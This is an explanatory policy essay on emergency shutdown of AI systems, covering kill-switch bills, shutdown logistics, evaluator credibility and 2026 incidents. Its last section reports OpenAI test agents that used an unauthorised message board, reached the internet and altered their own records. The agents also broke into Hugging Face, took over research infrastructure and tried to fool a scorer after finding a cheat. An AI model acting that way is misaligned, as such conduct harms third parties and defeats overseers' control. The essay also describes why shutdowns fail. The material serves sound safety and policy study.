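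Government evaluators could contribute through the consultation, because CAISI sits within the Commerce Department. They could supply much of what Homeland Security would need to know. According to Rozen, the bill defines its trigger, a "loss-of-control scenario", as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A transcript would show what the model did, the model's instructions would help show what the developer intended, and ability scores would help show whether the system could cause a catastrophe.

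That definition, though, requires the model to have already acted. A staged test in which a model sabotages imaginary research might not qualify, even if the result is alarming. The power is therefore better suited to real incidents, and evidence from those tends to arrive last.

James also reports that the bill exempts incidents that occur during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A good argument for some exemption is that companies would have a reason to test less aggressively if a bad result could bring a federal shutdown order. But OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during a security test, and the Anthropic break-ins and Mythos 5's attacks for AISI also happened during tests. If these tests count as red-teaming, Homeland Security could not have used the shutdown power in the incident that came just before the bill. Limiting the exemption to tests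 that stay inside a closed environment would avoid this problem.

The fine matters only if a company refuses to comply. In the earlier example, pausing a model for a week cost $100 million, or about $14 million a day, so obeying would be cheaper than paying the $20 million daily fine. But the fine adds up to about $7.3 billion a year, and a flagship model could plausibly bring in more than that. A company that believed it was weeks away from a decisive lead over its competitors might also choose to pay the fine.

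The bill is still pending. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's recommendations

California already has a law on frontier AI, but it gives officials no power to order a shutdown. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) records that Senate Bill 53, which sets baseline safety requirements, took effect this year, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation in September to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) notes that the order also revived the idea of a kill switch, which Newsom had vetoed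 in 2024.

A state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed on November 18. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system.

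Giving the company the first chance to halt makes sense because a willing developer can act faster than any official. But refusal isn't always obvious. A company might ask for one more day to check its logs, and then another. An evaluator with its own access to those logs could tell the state whether the company had a good reason to wait.

Several of the other recommendations would save time. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, so the state could get involved almost two weeks earlier. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, so that they find any faults in the procedure before an emergency. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give anyone checking that a halt was being followed some idea of normal use.

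The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose whom to hire. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the work continues. In an emergency, officials would rely on these auditors to tell them that a company had lost control of its product.

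None of this is law. Lost Coast Outpost reports that legislators could propose new bills from December 7, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Even if they succeed in 2027, California will have a working shutdown power only about three years after Newsom's veto.

### Other federal proposals and the EU

Three other federal proposals were pending in early December, and none is law either. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's December report *The strongest AI bills yet*. The outline of the SAFE AI Act includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to a trade blog post, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The revised FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security, penalise near misses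 and reportedly guarantee independent verification organisations a place inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, Transformer reported.

The MONITOR Act changes what happens to a model while officials have not made a decision. Under an emergency power, the model keeps running until an official acts, so delay favours the developer. If release needs approval, the model stays off the market until it is approved, and evaluators can take time to confirm a worrying result. The protection is weaker against a model that its developer is already using internally, and much of the danger in a fast takeoff could come from such models.

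Bureau of AI criticizes the triggers for being undefined. "Emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, so whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure what evidence meets the standard. A statute should probably be somewhat vague, because legislators can't foresee every incident. But a regulator could publish more exact triggers under the statute and update them as tests improve, which would give evaluators something definite to test for.

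Timing is a more basic problem. Transformer notes that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, far longer than the whole takeoff in Davidson's fast case. Any of these bills would also need President Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the administration has concentrated on winning the AI race against China and removing regulation it considers burdensome.

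EU law already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, The Next Web reported in August in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An authority that can both test a model and act on the result should lose less time passing evidence between bodies.

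But restricting sales in Europe does not switch off a model in an American data centre, so the power is much stronger against a dangerous product than against a system that its developer runs in-house. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes testing incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic from the law. If they are right, EU law has much the same gap that the red-teaming exemption could create in the AI Kill Switch Act.

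### Cutting the power

People often imagine cutting the power as a last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that if the US government decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state officials could legally cut off its electricity quickly.

They set out a ladder of responses, with the least disruptive first. Each has to go through different people, who face different obstacles:

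| Response | Who acts | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | Nobody is watching carefully enough |
| Voluntary network disconnection and withdrawal of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Incomplete records of the system's access |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies on infrastructure the developer does not control |
| Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or out of reach, and a court order takes time |
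| Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | Many private parties to reach, and ill-suited or untested legal powers |
| Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | On-site backup power, or hardware outside US jurisdiction |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise response. It also doesn't reliably work. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best. They think that if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

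They have in mind a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, rather than an all-out emergency, in which they think officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In their example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The system gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted system or the hardware. The firm has noticed nothing wrong.

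The data centre operator can stop the system but has little reason to. The customer pays its bills, and disconnecting a customer because a stranger said so could be a breach of contract. A finding from an evaluator the operator had heard of, backed by transcripts, would give the operator more reason to act, and it might then shut the system down without a court order.

Good evidence would also help if the case went to court. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn facts clearly show immediate and irreparable harm. An evaluator could supply some of those facts within hours. But the judge also needs a legal ground for the order, and while the shutdown bills are pending, the government would have to find one in existing laws. Ordinary litigation is far slower. In November, California sued OpenAI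 over the Hugging Face hack, about four months after the company disclosed it, seeking to hold OpenAI responsible for harm already done.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. This is somewhat unfair as a description of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain a working shutdown capability. California's report, published three weeks after their paper, goes further by recommending that developers demonstrate it. But both would place the duty on developers, and in the Brown example the developer has no control over the system, unless the duty forced it to write a shutdown right into its licences.

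A halt might also stall if people don't agree quickly enough that a system has crossed the threshold. The paper uses a definition of loss of control from the research organisation RAND, under which human oversight fails to "adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, and reasonable people can disagree about what counts as "adequately". Even with complete transcripts and a cooperative developer, investigators did not publish their analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's July test until October. People can agree privately before they publish, but a dispute about what a system was doing could easily last longer than the time officials have to act.

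Evaluators can shorten this dispute only if the parties have accepted them as judges beforehand. If the team and its method are unfamiliar, a reluctant company can contest the evaluators' report as well. This leaves open whether evaluators can also win the wider public's consent and keep officials from abusing the power.

### Britain's case against a national switch

In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch for powerful AI systems in Britain, describing it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (2026), from the Russian-language news site hronika.info, reports that Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect an out-of-control system, and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel later backed a similar proposal in the Commons.

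The UK government opposed an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). According to the BBC account relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government's main reason was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere or if someone developed it abroad. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a related argument against a UK AI law, which he said could cut Britain off from the newest models. He called such a law "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

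*Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who worries a great deal about AI, understands the British parliament's decision to reject an AI off switch. It also reports that a single country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from the providers and the operators of the whole infrastructure. Most leading models come from American companies, so a British order might not reach the hardware.

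The government's reasoning is sound if the aim is to stop a system everywhere, but less convincing for more modest aims. A British order could shut down a system in a British data centre, or disconnect a malfunctioning model from hospitals and banks while it kept running abroad. Reynolds's worry about access also seems to apply more to permanent regulation than to a power that ministers might never use, although companies would presumably take that power into account too.

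Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports another reply, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. The more the economy depends on a few foreign models, the more damage ministers would do by disconnecting one, and the stronger the evidence they would need first.

If Reynolds is right that no country can do this alone, Britain would gain most from being able to pass AISI's findings quickly to someone who can act. Most of the companies that could respond to them are in the United States, where the law on emergency shutdowns is unsettled. Neither country would need a kill switch law to agree on how AISI would send an urgent finding to CAISI and the developer, with named contacts on each side.

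### Which delays better evidence would shorten

Suppose someone spots a sign of serious trouble, and stopping the system would take 24 days under present arrangements. The figures below are made up to show how two kinds of preparation interact. The first is better evidence, which means a standing evaluation team that already has access, records and contacts. The second is legal power, which means an official can order a halt without first going to court.

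| Days needed to | At present | Better evidence only | Legal power only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the danger | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Find the system and who controls it | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Decide what to do | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Obtain a court order | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry out the halt and check it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 13 | 18 | 7 |

Better evidence saves eleven days and legal power saves six. Whether that is enough depends on how much time is left before the point of no return. With 20 days left, either one is enough. With 15 days, only better evidence is enough. With ten days, a country needs both, and would then finish with three days to spare. With five days, even both together are too slow, and only stops that take effect without waiting for a decision could help.

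Evaluators save time mainly on confirming the danger, tracing its source and choosing what measure to take. They also save some time on the decision itself, because officials have fewer facts to argue about. How much they save depends on access, since a team that first has to negotiate with the developer for transcripts could lose most of that time before it starts work.

Other delays would remain even if the evidence were perfect. Legislators would take just as long to create any missing legal power, and a developer could challenge an order in court. Officials would have to reach every company that controls part of the infrastructure, and a foreign government could refuse to help. Evidence would also do little to persuade a minister who accepts that a system is dangerous but is more afraid of falling behind China.

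Evaluation capacity could even delay a halt, because an official who knows that a second team will report on Friday can justify waiting until then. Governments can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for confirmation in advance and deciding what happens if it is missed, such as a short suspension of only the model in question.

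## Does independent evidence make drastic action legitimate?

An official who orders a halt needs engineers, data centre operators and sometimes foreign governments to comply. They are more likely to do so if they consider the order legitimate. "Legitimate" can mean that people accept a decision, or that it deserves their acceptance because someone with the right authority made it fairly and on good grounds. Decisions often have only one of these kinds of legitimacy. A government could win wide support for shutting down an unpopular company's harmless model, or order a justified halt that a company defies.

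Accurate independent tests make a halt more likely to deserve acceptance, while the evaluator's good reputation makes people more likely to accept it. A well-regarded evaluator with inaccurate tests would therefore be dangerous, because people would accept its mistaken conclusions.

### Before, during and after the decision

Legitimacy can come from authority that legislators granted before the crisis, from trusted evidence at the moment of action, or from a court or inquiry that later checks whether officials acted reasonably. Only the evidence takes time during the crisis, because the authority is already in place and the review can wait until the system is off.

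This makes a faster halt possible. In the earlier made-up example, a country with a standing evaluation team and the legal power to halt needed seven days, including three to confirm the danger. If the law let officials suspend a model on the first credible result, provided that a review followed, evaluators could confirm the danger with the model already off. The halt would then take four days instead of seven, which would meet a five-day deadline.

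The drawback is that when one flagged system in 12 is dangerous, as in the example with a single test, 11 of every 12 such suspensions stop a harmless system. People might tolerate this if the suspensions were short, the companies received compensation, and officials had said at the outset that most would prove unnecessary. Otherwise the first few would probably discredit the power to suspend. A review also can't give a company back the lead it lost to a competitor, and it is no use if the halt came after the point of no return.

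*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. Legislators could settle who gives the order, and much of what it covers, before any crisis. They can only partly settle when a shutdown is justified, because that depends on facts about a particular model that nobody has tested yet.

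### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has no kill switch law, but it has already used export controls to take two leading models offline. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on June 12, ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

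Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation, and had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It is much less clear that using a model remotely counts as exporting it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies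 it with computing power.

*License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, records that Anthropic worked with the government instead of going to court. The Commerce Department let a small group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after its letter.

So authority granted beforehand was enough to get the models switched off in an evening, but not to make the decision widely accepted. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticised the lack of a clear process and described a suspicion that senior officials were picking favourites. It also quoted Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The think tank CEPA observed that the shutdown had hurt people using the models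 to defend computer systems. The legal scholar Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejected the idea that Washington had deliberately aimed a kill switch at Europe, but could not say whether the order was a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one.

An evaluator with access and the trust of both sides could have answered some of these doubts by checking whether the jailbreak worked, how much it helped an attacker, and whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the same help. Testing several companies' models would have mattered most, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Even a careful report on Anthropic's models alone would have done little to ease the suspicion of favouritism.

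Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something like this two days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that third-party assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### What makes an evaluator credible to opponents

People who already favour a halt need little persuading, so the useful test of an evaluator's credibility is whether opponents of the halt believe its findings.

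People judging whether evidence is independent will look first at who controls the evaluator. METR depends on the companies for access, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. If CAISI had backed that order, Anthropic's defenders could have said that the department was judging its own decision. Germany is debating this problem before building its own institute. According to LawAI, the debate seems to be converging on a purely scientific and technical mandate, and interest groups want the institute kept clearly distinct from the regulators. The European Commission's arrangement, in which one body can both test a model and restrict it, is faster but more open to accusations of bias. A separate institute with a fixed procedure for passing urgent results to the regulator would probably lose only hours and would be easier to defend.

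Opponents will also ask what the evaluator stands to gain. This can be hard to work out, as Amazon's report in June shows. As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon had a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in Anthropic's model, which makes its report more believable. But Amazon also develops its own models, and outsiders could not tell which interest had prevailed. Independent evaluators have some stake in the result too, since it is easier to raise money for testing if AI looks dangerous.

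An evaluator can best answer that suspicion with a record of reporting when risk is low. In the earlier example, where one system in 100 was dangerous, an alarm meant a 48% chance of danger only because the test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless systems. If opponents believe the evaluator would flag half of harmless systems, then by Bayes' theorem the same alarm should raise their estimate of the danger to only 1.8%. The evaluator can persuade them that it rarely raises false alarms by publishing unexciting results, such as AISI's finding of no confirmed sabotage in four models. It has to do this before the crisis, because a week is too short to build up a record.

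If evaluators publish their methods, opponents can check the work or pay someone else to. But developers could train models to pass a published test, and the details of a jailbreak would help attackers. Evaluators can instead publish the design and scoring rules, keep the tasks secret, and let a second team, perhaps one the developer chooses, repeat the test under supervision.

Evaluators also risk their credibility when they move from findings to recommendations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public commenters send to US federal agencies, distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the range of policy options, from honest brokers, who use it to widen that range. An evaluator acting as a broker might report that officials could suspend the model, cut off its internet access or watch it more closely, and say what each would probably achieve.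 This gives opponents less reason to dismiss the findings as lobbying. Still, if only one of those options would work, the evaluator should say so, even if that makes it seem less neutral.

### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Government scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who led the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. On March 24, President Gerald Ford met with experts including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, and he announced the campaign the same day. Congress soon voted $135 million for it.

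The pandemic never came. Vaccination began in October and had reached more than 40 million people by mid-December, when officials suspended it because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Sencer lost his job, and the episode became a standard example of how public health officials lose trust, although how much they lost is hard to measure.

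Expert advice made the campaign acceptable at first, but not for long. The experts may still have been right to worry. If a pandemic like the one in 1918 had a one-in-ten chance of arriving, preparing for it would have been sensible, even though the preparations would have looked foolish afterwards nine times out of ten. AI evaluators who recommend a halt at a probability of 8% will be in the same position.

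The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in 1978, criticised officials for making a single decision to produce the vaccine and give it to people, when they could have produced it, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. One of Sencer's advisers, Russell Alexander, had favoured stockpiling and wanted to know what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds. Ford admitted that nobody knew how serious the threat was, but the government had not agreed on what would make it stop the vaccination programme.

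For an AI halt, the equivalent of stockpiling would be to prepare the shutdown, suspend the model briefly and set a date for deciding whether to continue. The CDC also had a stake in its own assessment of the threat, because it helped run the campaign. By summer the virus had still not spread, and a separate evaluator would have found it easier to report that the danger looked smaller.

### Iraq in 2003

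Before the Iraq war, independent evidence pointed against drastic action. In November 2002, the United Nations Security Council unanimously demanded that Iraq admit weapons inspectors, who returned that month. Their chief, Hans Blix, reported in January 2003 that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By March 7, he saw better cooperation and said that verifying disarmament would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

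The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later, without a further resolution authorising force. They relied on their own intelligence about Iraqi weapons, and an American-led search later found no stockpiles.

The inspectors failed to prevent the war, but their work gave later critics a standard to judge it by. Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that it had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. The first conclusion would have been harder to reach if inspectors had not been in Iraq, making progress and asking for more time. But the inquiry reported thirteen years after the invasion, which suggests that review after the fact is not enough on its own.

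Blix's criticisms of Iraq in January also made his March report harder to dismiss as sympathy for the regime. An AI evaluator gains credibility in the same way, by sometimes disappointing each side. But many governments and citizens opposed the war for reasons unrelated to the inspections, so the inspectors weren't responsible for all the damage to the war's legitimacy.

### How much evidence to require

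Even a government that trusts its evaluators must decide how strong their evidence should be before it acts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. And past evidence is a poor guide to unprecedented disasters, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful flights.

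Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and they see a risk of the same happening in AI. They criticise a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They point out that five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

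In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, the later version of that article, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) put more weight on gathering evidence. They write that policy must help generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to get evidence faster. This is close to the view of Casper and colleagues, who want regulation to aim first to identify, study and deliberate about risks. Both sides therefore have reason to support evaluators' access to models, whatever they think of a halt.

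The remaining disagreement matters more for a year-long national pause than for a week's suspension of one model, which is hardly a "highly committal policy".

Scientific consensus would be too demanding a standard in an emergency. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy* recommends that policymakers help experts reach consensus, and cites an international report on AI safety that brought together almost 100 experts. Such a report is valuable, but a process of that size is unlikely to finish during a takeoff lasting months. Requiring consensus before any halt would in practice mean never halting, so agreeing on thresholds in advance is more realistic.

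### What the public might accept

Polls from September 2026 suggest that many Americans would sympathize with a halt. In a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, 48% said AI was good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Among Kamala Harris's voters, 58% supported the pause, as did 44% of Donald Trump's.

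The size of this group depends on the choices pollsters offer. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Support for a pause might also fall once people lost a model they used at work every day.

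Neither AI companies nor the president could easily convince the public that a halt was justified. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. But 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

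That leaves an opening for independent evaluators, but support for independent standards does not show that respondents trust METR or CAISI, which most of them have probably never heard of. Evidence would not settle the matter for everyone, either. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans wanted 57% of the focus in policy debates to be on science and 42% on the public's values. Even if a test shows how likely a model is to cause harm, people with different values can disagree about how much risk to accept.

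The 30% who would stop development until its safety "can be evaluated" have also set a condition for resuming it. If no evaluators can do the testing, a pause on those terms has no agreed end.

### If leaders have already made up their minds

The argument so far may overstate evaluators' influence. In an emergency, leaders often act from fear or rivalry and look for supporting evidence afterwards. The inspectors did not stop the Iraq war, and the US government shut down Anthropic's models while the facts were still in dispute. Leaders can also ignore warnings. Trump has dismissed talk of existential risk and opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. Another alarming test result might not change his position.

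This seems largely right as an account of how leaders decide. But a leader's decision only starts a halt, and evidence can still affect whether companies, courts and other governments cooperate.

The effect of independent evidence on companies is the most doubtful. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours although it rejected the government's evidence, presumably because defying the Commerce Department would have had severe consequences. When the law is strong and a company has much to lose, officials may not need to persuade it. Persuasion matters more with a data centre operator that no order covers, or a developer that would rather pay the fine.

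If a company refuses to comply, the dispute can go to court. Had Anthropic sued, a judge might have had to weigh Sacks's account of the jailbreak against the company's, with little evidence from anyone outside the dispute. The government might still have won, because American judges often defer to it on national security, but they are less certain to defer when officials rely on an untested legal power.

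Evidence matters most to other countries, because the United States cannot order them to act. The Security Council authorised the 1991 Gulf War, and allies covered about $54 billion of its $61 billion cost. The United States paid for most of the 2003 Iraq War itself, after invading without the Council's authorisation. The comparison is loose, because in 1991 Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and the case for force was much clearer. Still, governments contribute more to an action they think is justified, and a halt may require a lot of their help if copies of a dangerous model are running in their data centres.

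A foreign government that distrusts Washington is unlikely to shut down those copies on Washington's word. It might do so if its own evaluators could repeat the test and get the same result. That could easily take weeks if they must first negotiate access and learn an unfamiliar method, but may take only a few days if they have already run joint tests with the Americans.

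## What can investigators learn after an incident?

When an AI system does something dangerous and people survive it, investigators can try to reconstruct what the system did and why. In a fast takeoff, there may be little time to use the findings before something worse happens. But unlike people who issue warnings, investigators don't have to predict whether a system will misbehave, which makes their job easier in that respect.

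Two incidents in July 2026 tested this kind of investigation. In one, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other was the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets.

### The signs before the break-in

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without access to the open internet, and OpenAI had left some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities.

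The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report and its shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No recorded response |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
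| June 27 | Activity in an ExploitGym run set off a security alert | Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service | Responders found a serious compromise, rebuilt the service and restarted testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 |
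| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident |
| July 19–21 | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym, connect the agents to Hugging Face and disclose its involvement |

Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's monitoring had already shown staff that agents in this evaluation were using a message board nobody had given them. In terms of the response-time test, staff had detected the problem and confirmed part of it, but then made the wrong decision. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could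 have" triggered an earlier response, while its shorter post says that they "should have".

It also took OpenAI a long time to recognise its own agents. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an apparently unrelated alert started the investigation that traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began.

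Switching the model off also took longer than one might expect. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation soon after the alert and reported by July 23 that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version. The earlier made-up example allowed one day to carry out and check a halt, but OpenAI took more than a week to find every copy, even though it was willing, was working on its own hardware, and faced no legal dispute.

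### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of this. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and how far they trust it.

METR agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29, eight days after the company's disclosure, and started work the same evening. It could probably move this quickly because it had worked with OpenAI before and had already published a list of questions that such an inquiry should answer. A team with no previous relationship with OpenAI would have spent part of the investigation period negotiating.

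OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that the company selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. A full copy of the main message board arrived so late on the last day that they had little time to study it. They told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and August 15. For the last visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that used the board. Allowing for overlap, the investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts.

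The extra data raised transcript coverage of the agents' activity on the board from about 30% on the second visit to a little over 90% in the final set. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that the team did not know until the third visit that agents had altered some of their own records, that one agent had coordinated much of the work, or how the agents' projects fitted together. The report would have missed all of this if the inquiry had ended on schedule.

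The investigators tested OpenAI's claim that the final set was nearly complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for whoever had written each one. The search traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent in the dataset. With one message in 100 untraced, the true gap could be as large as about 5%, so the check is good evidence that no large group of agents was missing. The check depends on the copy of the board being complete, which the investigators could only partly verify.

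Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, writes that the transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, then checked the most important claims by hand where they could. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

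### What the agents were trying to do

Between July 8 and 13, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents targeted Hugging Face mostly because they hoped to find out there how an automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without doing the work. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

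OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or other agents' logs, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, so the ranking of the reasons is more reliable than the exact numbers.

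Some agents helped the group by deliberately risking their own tasks to run experiments whose results only other agents could use. Agents with little time left came under pressure to volunteer. An evaluation that tests one agent at a time would probably not have revealed this behavior.

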